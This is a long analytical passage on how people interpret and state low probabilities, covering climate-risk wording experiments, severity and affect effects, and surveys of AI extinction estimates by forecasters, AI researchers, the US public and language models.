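But the last experiment by Juanchich, Teigen and Gourdon is the best evidence against extending their findings about "possible" to numbers. About 30 people said how many hours a laptop battery had "around a 10% chance" of lasting. If "10 percent" worked like "possible", they should have named the longest duration. Only 13 percent did. Two thirds named the shortest, which was correct because exactly 10 percent of the batteries had lasted that long. In the three other tasks, the lowest and highest outcomes were both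 correct, and people divided between them. The researchers concluded that people take numerical probabilities literally.

The groups were small, and everyone had the true frequencies in front of them, so the task amounted to matching a number to a chart. The experiment therefore shows that people can treat 10 percent as a frequency when they know the frequencies. It is weaker evidence about people who state a probability for an AI catastrophe, because they have no such chart.

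### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

The largest recent set of experiments is about climate forecasts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, uses "unlikely" for probabilities below 33 percent. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared "unlikely" with positive phrases such as "a small probability" in eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants.

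In the first two experiments, people thought "unlikely" and "a small possibility" expressed roughly the same probability, between 15 and 24 percent on average. In the second, they rated "unlikely" slightly higher. But when participants chose how to finish a sentence about a flood, the phrase made a large difference. After "unlikely", 97 percent chose a reason why the flood would not happen, compared with 20 percent after "a small possibility". The effect size, phi, was 0.78 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, which is unusually large for a psychology experiment.

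The wording also changed what participants believed about the science. They imagined a televised discussion in which a climate scientist commented on a temperature rise of 3 degrees. When the scientist called it "unlikely", 48 percent thought the scientist disagreed with the others, compared with 22 percent for "a small possibility" (phi = 0.31). When participants were asked to pick a sea-level rise that was "unlikely", 60 percent picked one that none of the climate models had produced, compared with 11 percent for "a small possibility" (phi = 0.53). Many readers evidently take "unlikely" to mean that nothing supports the forecast.

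A third experiment put the phrases into newspaper headlines. Participants thought that many more scientists would agree with a forecast of warming in Australia when it used "a small possibility". The difference was 1.17 standard deviations, which is very large. For a forecast of declining rainfall in Africa, the difference was only 0.21, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the subject.

The fifth experiment included a number. About 200 people read each of four forecasts, all attributed to the IPCC, and said whether the wording drew their attention to the event happening or not happening.

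| Forecast | Attention on the event happening | Perceived agreement, out of 100 scientists |
|---|---|---|
| "It is unlikely" that warming will reach 3 degrees | 34 percent | 42 |
| "There is a small probability" that it will | 75 percent | 59 |
| "There is a 10–33% probability" that it will | 79 percent | 62 |
| "It is likely" that warming will not reach 3 degrees | 39 percent | 40 |

The third row gives the most direct evidence that people read a low number as a sign that something is possible. Four in five people who read "10–33%" focused on the possibility that the planet would warm by 3 degrees, even though the forecast gave at least a 67 percent chance that it would not. But the range went up to one third, and most participants already believed in the danger. People might respond differently to a single figure of 1 percent for something they had never considered.

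It is also unclear whether thinking about an event makes people worry about it. In the fifth experiment, the four forecasts caused about the same level of concern. In the sixth, with 873 participants, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely", and the wording accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in concern for temperature and 5 percent for winter rainfall. Juanchich and colleagues suggest that "unlikely" might alarm some readers because it sounds like denial. Stating a small probability as a warning therefore reliably gets people to think about the event, but doesn't reliably make them more afraid of it.

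An earlier experiment measured behaviour by having 55 students read landslide forecasts in a computer game and decide whether to evacuate an area. A correct evacuation earned 20 points and an unnecessary one lost 5. Staying earned nothing if there was no landslide and lost 50 points if there was one. Evacuating was therefore worth 70 points more than staying if a landslide came, and 5 points less if none did. By the formula that doctors use, the action threshold was 1/(1 + 70/5), or about 6.7 percent. The true chance of a landslide was 1, 10, 33 or 66 percent, and the forecasts described it using either the IPCC's negative terms or positive ones such as "a small probability".

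The students evacuated more often when they read the positive terms. They failed to evacuate before a landslide in 6 percent of decisions, compared with 11 percent for the negative terms, but evacuated needlessly in 31 percent, compared with 17 percent. They made more mistakes overall but still scored higher, because missing a landslide lost them so many points. So for a 10 percent risk, which was above the threshold, "there is a very small probability" would have been better advice than the IPCC's "very unlikely." But the positive terms may simply have made the students think more about landslides, without leading them to believe that the forecaster had compared the risk with a threshold.

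People also tend to treat positive phrases from different speakers as reinforcing each other, whereas they average numerical forecasts. If two analysts each say that a share is "rather likely" to rise, people often conclude that a rise is "quite likely". Ten scientists who all say "there is a real chance of disaster" may therefore sound more worrying than one does, while ten who all say "10 percent" will probably still sound like 10 percent. So numbers are better suited to reporting a belief than to sounding an alarm.

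### The same number in different settings

*Context affects the interpretation of low but not high numerical probabilities* (Bilgin and Brenner, 2013) proposes that people who hear a low probability look for reasons why the event might happen if they think such events are common, and for reasons why it won't if they think such events are rare. In five experiments, the perceived base rate (how common people thought such events were) affected how they interpreted low probabilities more than how they interpreted high ones.

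This could explain why the same "10 percent" chance of human extinction terrifies some people and reassures others. A listener who thinks of extinction as something that never happens will hear a 90 percent chance of survival, while one who thinks new technologies regularly cause accidents will hear a warning. The two can agree about the number and what the speaker meant, but react differently because they have different ideas of what is normal.

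Context affects how people interpret even numerical probabilities. In *The Interpretation of "Likely" Depends on the Context, but "70%" Is 70%-Right?*, Windschitl and Weber (1999) gave participants experts' numerical forecasts and asked them to rate how certain the events felt on a scale without numbers. The ratings changed with the setting even though the forecasts stayed the same. For example, a 30 percent chance of malaria might feel higher to a traveller going to a tropical swamp than to one going to a beach resort, although a good forecaster would already have taken the destination into account. Some of the effect remained when they separated it from base rates, and they attributed it to how well the event fitted people's image of the situation.

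People also judge a probability by the figures presented with it. In four experiments reported in *Context and the Interpretation of Likelihood Information*, Windschitl, Martin and Flugstad told participants how common a fictitious disease was among women and among men, then asked how vulnerable one group was. Participants compared that group with the other, so the same rate seemed more serious beside a lower one. The same contrast probably affects public debate, where "10 percent" sounds almost soothing after a speaker says 90 percent but alarming after one says one in a million.

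Speakers make a similar comparison when they choose their words. Juanchich and colleagues cite earlier research in which people more often called a 30 percent probability "unlikely" if somebody had just said 50 percent, but "a chance" if somebody had just said 10 percent. Speakers use these words to correct the previous speaker. Someone who says "there's a 10 percent chance" might likewise be contradicting a person who treats the risk as zero, and the exact figure would then matter less than the correction.

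There is also some evidence that low numbers make events seem less probable. Karmarkar and Kupor (2023) told participants that people had a 58 percent chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Participants who also saw the total broken down by type of flea, with figures such as 8 and 10 percent, rated the infection as less likely than those who saw only the total. Karmarkar and Kupor suggested that the low figures had made participants think about the infection being unlikely, in which case a string of small probabilities would reassure readers.

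Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, found that faulty arithmetic explains much of this effect. When they reanalysed the original data, most participants had answered near 58 percent, and a small group who gave very low answers accounted for much of the difference. They then repeated the first experiment with 200 people and asked them to explain their answers. Some had averaged the separate figures instead of adding them. The effect disappeared among participants who mentioned the 58 percent total, but was 1.17 standard deviations among those who didn't. The effect is real, but it gives only weak support to the idea that figures around 10 percent make people think "this won't happen". The results do suggest that a speaker who splits a catastrophe into several routes, each with its own small probability, should also state the total.

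A stated number may also have little to do with what a person fears. Windschitl imagines a smoker who reports a 45 percent chance of dying from lung cancer. That number could be an isolated belief, separate from the gut feeling that influences whether he smokes. Windschitl adds that people often make up such answers on the spot, and that smokers' estimates depended on whether the question listed alternatives to lung cancer. If numbers can be this loosely connected to behaviour, someone who says 10 percent and does nothing about it isn't necessarily insincere, and those who campaign day and night may be acting on something other than the 10 percent they report.

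### Severe outcomes

People interpret the same probability word as a higher number when the outcome is worse, which psychologists now call the severity effect. *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (Elke Weber and Denis Hilton, 1990) reported it in medical scenarios. The effect is hard to measure because severe illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, and people give lower numbers to rarer events. In *Communicating Environmental Risks*, Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011) therefore varied how harmful an event would be without changing how common it seemed. In three studies, participants again assigned higher probabilities to the severe events.

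One explanation is tact. A doctor who thinks that a tumour is probably malignant may say "possibly" to soften the news, and patients who know this adjust the probability upward. Another is that underestimating a serious threat usually does more harm than overestimating it, so people assume a higher probability to be safe.

The second explanation resembles threshold thinking, but a worse harm should lower the threshold for action, not raise the probability. Suppose a listener takes "unlikely" to mean 15 percent for a small flood and 25 percent for one that would do ten times as much damage. The expected loss should be ten times as high for the larger flood, but her figures make it almost 17 times as high because she has counted the severity twice.

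Both experiments asked people to turn words into numbers. A listener who hears "10 percent" has no word to translate, so the severity effect can't work in quite the same way, although a severe outcome may still make 10 percent feel larger. The effect could also influence the speaker. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is "unlikely" and has to put a number on the word may choose 10 percent, where they would have chosen 3 percent for something trivial. They would believe their estimate was honest, but the severity of the outcome would have raised it.

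Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag (2003) asked science students to put a 10 percent chance into words, and the students chose stronger probability words for a hurricane than for snow flurries. This is about the closest research has come to showing that speakers use probability language to say that a risk matters. But the experiment fixed the number, so the students could adjust only the words. Perhaps people don't adjust numbers because they can express enough concern in words. If so, we should expect people to use percentages less often than words to say that a risk is serious enough to act on.

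Official scales for describing risk can also use words that imply a judgment about severity. In 1996 Kenneth Calman, then England's chief medical officer, proposed that doctors call a medical risk "high" if it exceeded 1 percent, "moderate" between 0.01 and 1 percent, and "low" below that. Students and even doctors usually take "high risk" to mean a probability of 40 or 50 percent, and "low risk" to mean 5 to 10 percent. A surgeon who followed Calman's scale could therefore call a 5 percent risk "high" while a patient unfamiliar with the scale called it "low." When a procedure caused complications in 2 of every 1,000 patients, people also found the complications more disturbing if the description called them a high risk.

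### When fear crowds out probability

In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested how much probability matters when an outcome arouses strong feelings. In one experiment, participants said what they would pay to avoid a chance of either losing 20 dollars or receiving a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The chance was 1 percent for some participants and 99 percent for others. The median offer to avoid losing the money rose from 1 dollar at 1 percent to 18 dollars at 99 percent, while the median offer to avoid the shock rose only from 7 dollars to 10.

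The answers about the shock are inconsistent with expected loss. Paying 7 dollars to avoid a 1 percent chance implies that a certain shock would be as bad as losing 700 dollars, yet people who faced an almost certain shock would pay only 10. People responded to a 1 percent chance nearly as strongly as to a certainty, which is roughly what Cheney's doctrine recommends. Sunstein calls this probability neglect. If extinction frightens people as the shock did, the exact figure in a forecast would make little difference to its audience.

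Another of Rottenstreich and Hsee's experiments, which involved a pleasant outcome, later failed to replicate. In a small student sample, most people preferred 50 dollars to a kiss from their favourite film star if they were certain to get whichever they chose, but most preferred the kiss if they had only a 1 percent chance of getting either. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this with thousands of participants in *Many Labs 2*, a large international replication project. About half chose the kiss in each condition, and the small difference between conditions went in the opposite direction. Because this experiment didn't involve fear, its failure to replicate doesn't refute the result about shocks, but it does weaken the general claim that strong feelings make people insensitive to probability.

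McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, doubt that emotion is the cause and argue that the effect depends on whether the outcome is money. People can easily work out 1 percent of 20 dollars but not 1 percent of an electric shock, so they pay less attention to the probability when they have to price a shock. This explanation would also apply to extinction, and it attributes the neglect of probability to a difficult calculation rather than to emotion.

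*The Affect Gap in Risky Choice* (Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz, 2014) reports evidence that fits the original idea better. Participants chose between drugs that had different chances of causing unpleasant side effects, and between lotteries in which they could lose the amounts of money they considered equivalent to those side effects. Many people chose differently in the two cases, and when choosing drugs they often seemed to avoid the worse side effect whatever its probability. This resembles maximin, except that these participants knew the probabilities but gave them less attention.

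All of these experiments gave people a probability and measured their response, so they don't show whether frightened people mean the numbers they state themselves. A forecaster might arrive at 10 percent after years of careful thought, and would have said 3 percent if the evidence had been weaker, yet feel the same dread in either case. Neglect of probability can explain why such a person demands the same policies at either figure, so that demand is a poor test of whether the estimate is sincere.

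### What a test for thresholds would need

A probability used as a threshold marker, to signal whether a risk is high enough to act on, should vary with the cost of acting. Suppose a speaker believes that a dam has a 3 percent chance of failing. If she wants to give an estimate, she will say "3 percent" whether strengthening the dam would cost 1 million dollars or 1 billion. If she only wants to convey whether the risk is high enough to act on, she might say "10 percent" when the repair is cheap and "practically zero" when it is ruinously expensive, even though her belief about the dam is the same. Listeners who expected this would also infer a different probability from "10 percent" once they knew the price of the repair.

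None of these experiments varied the cost of acting while keeping the evidence the same. The severity experiments changed the harm, which lowers the threshold for action but also gives doctors a reason to be tactful and listeners a reason to be afraid. The costs in the landslide game never changed. The migraine study showed that people hear recommendations in words, and the financial experiments showed something similar for the choice between words and numbers, but the direction of a phrase can convey a recommendation without implying a threshold. We would expect each result if people sometimes used low numbers to say that a risk had passed the threshold for action, but each also has at least one simpler explanation.

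The evidence that people read low probabilities as markers of possibility is stronger, mainly because of the sentence completions at 30 percent and the attention people gave to warming after reading "10–33%". But there is still no direct test showing that people respond to 5 percent the same way as to 15 percent. The battery experiment came closest to testing whether people take 10 percent literally, and they did.

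The participants were mostly students, American online workers and members of the British public, and few had ever produced a forecast professionally. Experts who handle probabilities every day might take numbers more literally, though the avalanche forecasters' disagreement about "likely" suggests that expertise doesn't make people agree about words. Most of the numbers were near 30 percent, or stood for words that people place between 15 and 35 percent. Few were below 10 percent, the main exceptions being the electric shock and a few of the landslide forecasts.

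Nobody seems to have run these tests on human extinction. Participants who judge a flood or a migraine know roughly how often such things happen and can imagine the aftermath, but neither is true of extinction. If Bilgin and Brenner are right that the perceived base rate determines which way people interpret a low probability, then how people interpret "a 10 percent chance of extinction" depends on a base rate they have to make up.

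## Surveys that ask for the probability of extinction

In most of those experiments, people reacted to a probability that someone else had chosen. Surveys about AI ask respondents to estimate the probability themselves, for an event that has never happened. Many of the figures quoted in public come from these surveys, including the 5 percent often attributed to AI researchers. The surveys have also produced the best evidence that such figures can depend on how the question is asked.

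### Two percent or 1 in 30 million

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its existential risk tournament, the XPT, from June to October 2022. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the participants. Alongside the tournament, the institute asked 912 college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, some of the same questions. The graduates' median answer was 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI.

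The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again with a different answer format. Respondents first saw ten examples of odds, including a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. For each risk, they filled in the X in "1-in-X". The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

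Two percent is 1 in 50, so the second answer about AI is 600,000 times smaller than the first. When answering in percentages, the typical graduate thought AI was 6,000 times as likely to end humanity as lightning is to kill a given person. In the other format, the typical answer made extinction from AI less likely than a random baby growing up to be president. The gap is large enough to reverse a decision. The 10-billion-dollar safety programme discussed earlier is worth buying if the chance of extinction is above 1 in 80,000. Two percent is 1,600 times higher than that threshold, and 1 in 30 million is 375 times lower.

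The ratio between the two risks changed little, though. The median for extinction from AI was 40 percent of the median for all extinction in the first format and 50 percent in the second. This is only suggestive, because a ratio of medians may not match the ratio individual respondents had in mind. But it is consistent with respondents having a rough idea of how AI compares with other dangers and no idea of the absolute level. They could then rank the risks sincerely without having a stable number to report.

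The survey can't show what caused the drop, because the institute changed two things at once. It replaced percentages with "1 in X" and added the examples. The examples could have caused most of the drop by reminding people how rare some events are, or by suggesting that answers in the millions were normal. The format could also matter by itself, since people mostly see percentages between 1 and 99, in opinion polls and weather forecasts, but see odds of one in a million when they read about lotteries.

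Separating the effect of the answer format from the effect of the examples would take at least four groups. Two would see no examples, and one of these would answer in percentages and the other in "1 in X" form. The other two would see the same examples, written as odds for one group and as percentages for the other (0.0003 percent for death by lightning). A fifth group could answer in "1 in X" form after reading about ordinary chances, such as rolling a five with one die. If its answers stayed near 1 in 50, the rare examples would explain the lower estimates.

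Research on risk communication gives a little support to the idea that format matters. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally perceive a "5% chance" as less likely or risky than "1 in 20 people". Someone who wants to express a given amount of worry might therefore give a higher probability when answering in percentages than when answering in odds. This effect would be in the same direction as the survey difference, but nothing suggests that it could produce a 600,000-fold gap. The same article advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, which the list of examples required people to do. Some respondents may have lost track of how much smaller a chance becomes with each extra zero.

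Apparently nobody has published an experiment that separates the two changes, or one in which AI researchers give odds after seeing examples. Morris described plans in 2023 to study how forecasters handle tiny probabilities. One idea was to name a familiar risk, such as a lightning strike, and ask forecasters whether their own estimate was higher or lower. Morris says the problem is that people usually treat very small chances as zero, but inflate them when asked to think about the event. Answering a survey question about extinction requires thinking about it, so the question may create some of the concern it measures.

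Morris also mentions that, if forecasters can't reliably distinguish 0.001 percent from 0.000001 percent, some advocates of extreme caution would treat the smaller figure as if it were the larger one. But respondents who can't tell small chances apart may also write 2 percent when they believe the chance is far lower, in which case their answers already include a cautious upward adjustment.

An easy improvement would be to show respondents their answer both as a percentage and as a 1-in-N chance, and let them revise it. Someone who wrote 2 percent would also see 1 in 50, and someone who wrote 1 in 30 million would also see about 0.000003 percent. If people then settled on a common figure, it would be easier to treat as a belief. If they were content with two answers 600,000 times apart, neither number could be a serious estimate.

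### Forecasters who use the small end of the scale

The tournament's participants answered in percentages, and they don't seem to have had the graduates' trouble. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent for AI, which is below 1 percent and not a round number, 0.074 percent for nuclear war, and 0.0043 percent for natural causes. People who only wanted to say that each of these could happen would have had no reason to give AI a probability almost 90 times that of natural causes.

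The experts on AI gave a median probability of 3 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, about eight times the superforecasters' figure. They also gave lower medians for shorter periods, 0.02 percent by 2030 and 1.1 percent by 2050. Both sets of figures therefore look like estimates, though either could be inaccurate.

Individual answers varied far more than the medians. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, a handful of participants, most of them superforecasters, answered exactly zero to the extinction questions. With the zeros removed, the middle 90 percent of answers about AI ran from roughly one in a million to 37 percent. A literal zero would mean that no evidence could change the forecaster's mind, which is an odd position for a skilled forecaster. The zeros more likely mean "too small to bother with", which would mean that even experts in probability sometimes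 use numbers loosely.

Morris reports that after months of argument, participants disagreed about AI extinction nearly as much at the end of the tournament as at the beginning. Experts and superforecasters often agreed about what would happen in the next few years, so events in those years couldn't show who was right about 2100. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. That may help explain why the experts' figure is higher, but it gives no reason to think they meant it less.

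### What AI researchers were asked

The 5 percent figure comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers in four rounds since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents who had published at six leading venues. Each respondent received one of three questions at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause and the time limit.

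| Cause and time limit in the question | Answers | Mean | Median | Width of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 16.2 percent | 5 percent | 19 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 19.4 percent | 10 percent | 29 points |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4 percent | 5 percent | 19.9 points |

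The outcome is broader than in the tournament, where extinction meant that almost nobody survived. It also includes a world in which humans live on without any power. Some respondents mentioned such outcomes in their comments, so calling the result a 5 percent "risk of extinction" may overstate how many researchers expect everyone to die.

Respondents gave the highest probabilities to the second question, although it describes only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome (deliberate misuse is another). Its probability should therefore be no higher than the first question's. The means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 standard errors, so the difference is probably not due to chance. Mentioning a loss of control probably made the danger easier to imagine.

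Adding the 100-year limit, by contrast, hardly changed the answers, perhaps because most respondents expect the danger to come within that time if it comes at all.

Nearly all respondents also answered a fourth question, which asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100 percent among possible long-run effects, from good to bad. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes, with human extinction as the example, was again 5 percent, but the mean was only 9 percent. This category is at least as broad as extinction and disempowerment, and the question assumes the technology will arrive, so one would expect a higher mean than in the other three questions. Requiring answers to total 100 percent seems to have reduced the largest ones.

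That is about the closest the survey comes to testing how question format affects experts' answers, and the means differed by roughly a factor of two. Questions about dates showed another format effect of the same size. Researchers who were given fixed probabilities and asked for the years put an even chance of such machines 17 years away, while those who were given fixed years and asked for the probabilities put it 34 years away. The form of a question clearly affects AI researchers' answers, though neither comparison involved odds as small as one in a million.

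### The dispute over the 5 percent

Critics of the survey believe that many respondents think an AI catastrophe is extremely unlikely but not impossible. These respondents are used to percentages between 1 and 99, so they choose one that feels low on that scale, such as 5 percent. They might have written 1 in a million if the survey had shown them the odds of dying from lightning, because 5 percent, or 1 in 20, sounds enormous next to those odds. On this reading, an answer of 5 percent means only that a catastrophe could happen.

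Katja Grace, who has led all the surveys, answers this objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). She points out that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001 percent and feels they must enter a whole number would naturally choose 0 or 1, and seems unlikely to choose 5. She would not be surprised if many of the zeros and ones in the data stood for tiny fractions of a percent, but correcting them would not change the median and would barely change the mean.

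This is a good argument against the idea that respondents were rounding, but a weaker one against the idea that they were anchored, meaning that the range of numbers they had in mind pulled their answers upward. Someone choosing a percentage that feels low, rather than rounding a belief to the nearest whole number, could choose 5, although 1 feels lower and was available. The answer form also seems to have accepted decimals, since the middle half of answers spanned 19.9 points, which could hardly happen with whole numbers alone. Quartiles of 0.1 and 20 percent would fit that spread. If so, about a quarter of the researchers who considered the next 100 years gave 0.1 percent or less, and they had no trouble expressing a very low probability.

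Grace also asks, if 5 percent means less than 1 percent, does 10 percent mean less than 2, and what does 50 percent mean? Many respondents gave these higher answers. She argues that it would be strange if those answers were also confused attempts to write minuscule numbers, and just as strange if many people really believed the probability was above 10 percent but very few believed it was around 5.

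The critics' argument doesn't require every respondent to be confused, however. In the question about long-run effects, 57.8 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. If a little over one in seven of those people really believed the chance was tiny, the true median would fall below 5 percent, though it would take many more to push it far below. In the general question about AI advances, the width of the middle half of the answers suggests that the lower quartile was 1 percent, so about three quarters of respondents gave 1 percent or more. For the true median to fall below 1 percent, at least a third of those respondents would have to believe the chance was lower than 1 percent. That many AI researchers could have answered so loosely, but the college graduates' answers are the only direct evidence for it.

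Grace doubts how much that evidence shows. She knows of only one study that found the effect, which she calls "extreme and surprising". Even if the effect were common among people with quantitative training, someone would still have to show that the lower answers were more reliable. She is right that there is no more reason to treat "1 in 30 million" as the graduates' true belief than "2 percent". But if the same people gave both answers, the sensible conclusion is that neither is reliable.

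Her last argument is that if comparisons with other rare events have such a strong and lasting effect, people who think harder about AI should eventually come across such events and lower their estimates. But respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's. The critics can reply that someone who has already told people "5 percent" will find it hard to switch to one in a million. People who find AI dangerous are also more likely to spend time thinking about it, so the comparison doesn't show how reflection changes any one person's estimate.

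Grace reports that the median was still 5 percent among respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought, including people who couldn't remember thinking about it at all. She offers this as a reply to the suspicion that the survey attracted researchers who were already worried, and it is strong evidence against that suspicion. But if people who have barely considered the question and people who have studied it both tend to say 5 percent, they may be choosing the number partly from a shared sense of what a low but serious risk sounds like.

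The extinction figures also changed little while other forecasts moved. In the 2022 survey, conducted before the launch of ChatGPT, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060. In the 2023 survey, conducted after the launch, that date was 2047. The medians for the two extinction questions that appeared in both years remained at 5 and 10 percent, and the means changed by about a percentage point or less. The mean for extremely bad long-run outcomes fell from 14 to 9 percent. Respondents may be using the extinction figures as slogans, or they may think the danger depends on whether people can control such machines rather than on when they build them.

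People who quote the numbers often claim more for them than Grace does. She describes them as rough estimates and thinks they justify urgent, more careful analysis rather than action based on the exact figures. She thinks they are mainly useful for refuting the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. A true median of 3 percent would refute that idea as well as one of 8 percent, but a true median of one in a million would not, so the dispute over what respondents mean matters to her case.

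AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, gives a median of 10 percent and a mean of 18 percent for extinction or permanent severe disempowerment. It reports that 1,489 people answered, about a tenth of those contacted, compared with 15 percent in 2023. The answers were almost two years old at publication, so they don't reflect anything that happened in 2025 or 2026. If these figures come from the general question, the median doubled from 5 percent while the mean rose by less than 2 points.

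### Why the median jumps from 5 to 10

A median can double like this when answers bunch on round numbers. If many people say 5, many say 10 and few say anything in between, the median stays at 5 until just over half of the sample has reached 10, and then it jumps. In the 2023 results, between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent, depending on the question about extinction or disempowerment. Only the question about losing control had a median of 10, so that must be where the share passed half. A journalist who compared medians would say that one risk was twice as large as another, although the share of researchers at 10 percent or more differed by about ten points at most.

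The published results also allow a minimum estimate of how many respondents answered exactly 5 percent. In the question about long-run effects, 42.2 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes less than a 5 percent chance. The median was 5 percent, so at least half must have answered 5 or less, which means at least 7.8 percent of the sample, or about 210 people, answered exactly 5. About 20 percent of the sample answered at least 5 but less than 10, and at least two in five of those people chose the bottom of that range. The number who answered exactly 5 is probably much larger, because this calculation counts only the people needed to bring the median to 5.

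Respondents also gave round answers when the question wasn't about catastrophe. When Grace and colleagues asked about explosive technological progress after machines surpass humans at every task, the median was 20 percent for the first two years and 80 percent for the first thirty. Both medians had been the same in 2016 and 2022. Nobody supposes that the 80 percent was a disguised call for action, so the roundness of "5" and "10" is weak evidence that respondents meant those answers as one. The roundness seems more likely to reflect how researchers answer any question about an uncertain future.

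Some round answers cover a much wider range of beliefs than others. Suppose people choose the nearest step from 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent. Someone who says 10 percent then believes something between 7.5 and 15 percent, and the top of that range is only twice the bottom. Someone who says 1 percent might believe anything from 0.5 to 3 percent. If that person also refuses to answer zero for an event that could happen, "1 percent" could even stand for one in a thousand or one in a billion. Someone who rounds honestly can therefore be wrong by a factor of millions at 1 percent, but by very little at 10 percent. So 1 percent is a much more natural way than 10 percent to say only that an event is possible, unless people choose 10 percent for some reason other than rounding.

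Researchers can partly check how precisely a person meant an answer by comparing it with the rest of their questionnaire. Someone who writes 3, 12 and 65 elsewhere probably means 5 when they write 5, while someone who uses only multiples of ten and a few small numbers probably means a rough figure. The data from the 2023 survey are public, so researchers could use them to see how coarsely each person rounds. They could not tell whether someone who always rounds to the nearest ten chose 10 for extinction because they believed the probability was close to that or because 10 sounded serious enough.

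### When the public says 1 percent and 15 percent

The figure given for ordinary Americans' estimates depends heavily on which average a report quotes. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Jamie Elsey and David Moss, 2023) describes an online poll of 2,407 adults, conducted in June 2023 for the research group Rethink Priorities, with results adjusted to match the US population. Respondents gave the percentage likelihood that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 percent, the median was 15 percent and the mean was 26 percent. An estimated 13 percent of the population would say exactly zero.

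All three averages are correct, but each gives a different impression of public opinion. A reader given the 1 percent figure will picture people who accept that extinction is possible but dismiss the danger. The 26 percent figure suggests widespread alarm, although a minority with very high answers accounts for much of that average. Elsey and Moss recommend showing the whole distribution. They also warn that respondents may not grasp exactly what their stated probability implies, and that answers could be very sensitive to the wording and response options.

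Their earlier poll supports the warning. In April 2023 they had asked about the same danger with a scale of words instead of numbers, and an estimated 66 percent of Americans chose "not at all likely". In June, half gave a probability of 15 percent or more. If opinion hadn't shifted in those two months and the questions were otherwise equivalent, at least 16 percent of Americans would have both called extinction "not at all likely" and given it a chance of 15 percent or more. Few people would board a plane with a 15 percent chance of crashing, and almost nobody would call the crash "not at all likely".

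People's reported feelings fit the words better than the numbers. In the June poll, an estimated 68 percent said they worried at most a little in daily life about the negative effects of AI, almost the same as in April. Yet 59 percent agreed with a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Many people seem to want governments to act on a danger they seldom think about. These attitudes can be consistent, since most people also want governments to prepare for pandemics without worrying about one every day. But such low levels of worry make it hard to treat the 15 percent as a considered forecast.

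Disagreement with the statement doesn't necessarily imply a low probability either. In a follow-up study of people's reasons, reported in Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation*, 36 percent of those who disagreed thought other priorities were more important, and they often mentioned climate change. Someone can hold that view whether they put the probability of extinction at 1 percent or 15 percent, because it concerns what else the effort could achieve.

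The graduates in the institute's survey gave a median of 2 percent for the same outcome by the same year. Several differences could explain why the American public's median was more than seven times as high. The graduates were more educated, and they answered in 2022, before AI became a regular subject in the news. The American poll also included a question about a statement that mentions extinction from AI, which may have made the idea seem more credible. Both surveys used percentages, so the response format is not the only thing that affects the answers.

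### Ten percent from 241 language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, word for word. Kauk asked each model five times at each available level of reasoning. The median was 10.0 percent and the mean was 10.2, with the middle 90 percent of models between 3.5 and 15.8. The researchers' answers had a standard deviation five times as large, and the middle 90 percent of them ranged from 0 to 70.

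Kauk's prompt asked for a probability between 0 and 1 with as many decimal places as necessary, so a model could have answered 0.0004 as easily as 0.1. The prompt also listed no rare or familiar events. The models' tendency to answer near 10 percent must therefore come from their training or from the wording of the question.

Kauk concludes that the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by the later training that developers use to guide a model's behaviour. The result shouldn't be counted as 241 separate votes for 10 percent. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of text, including published surveys and articles about them. In 18 percent of the explanations that accompanied the answers, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities, and Kauk notes that more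 may have done so in reasoning he did not analyse. He adds that AI systems may therefore convey a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

The models' answer of 10 percent lies between the median (5 percent) and the mean (16.2 percent) of the researchers who answered this question, so the models did not simply reproduce the survey. Ten percent is also the median for the question about losing control, which 88 percent of the models' answers named as the most likely cause. Because the figure is so common in writing about AI, it may have become the standard reply, as a person who has read the same articles might say "about 10 percent" without having worked anything out. If people do this too, agreement on 10 percent among those who follow the debate is weaker evidence than it appears.

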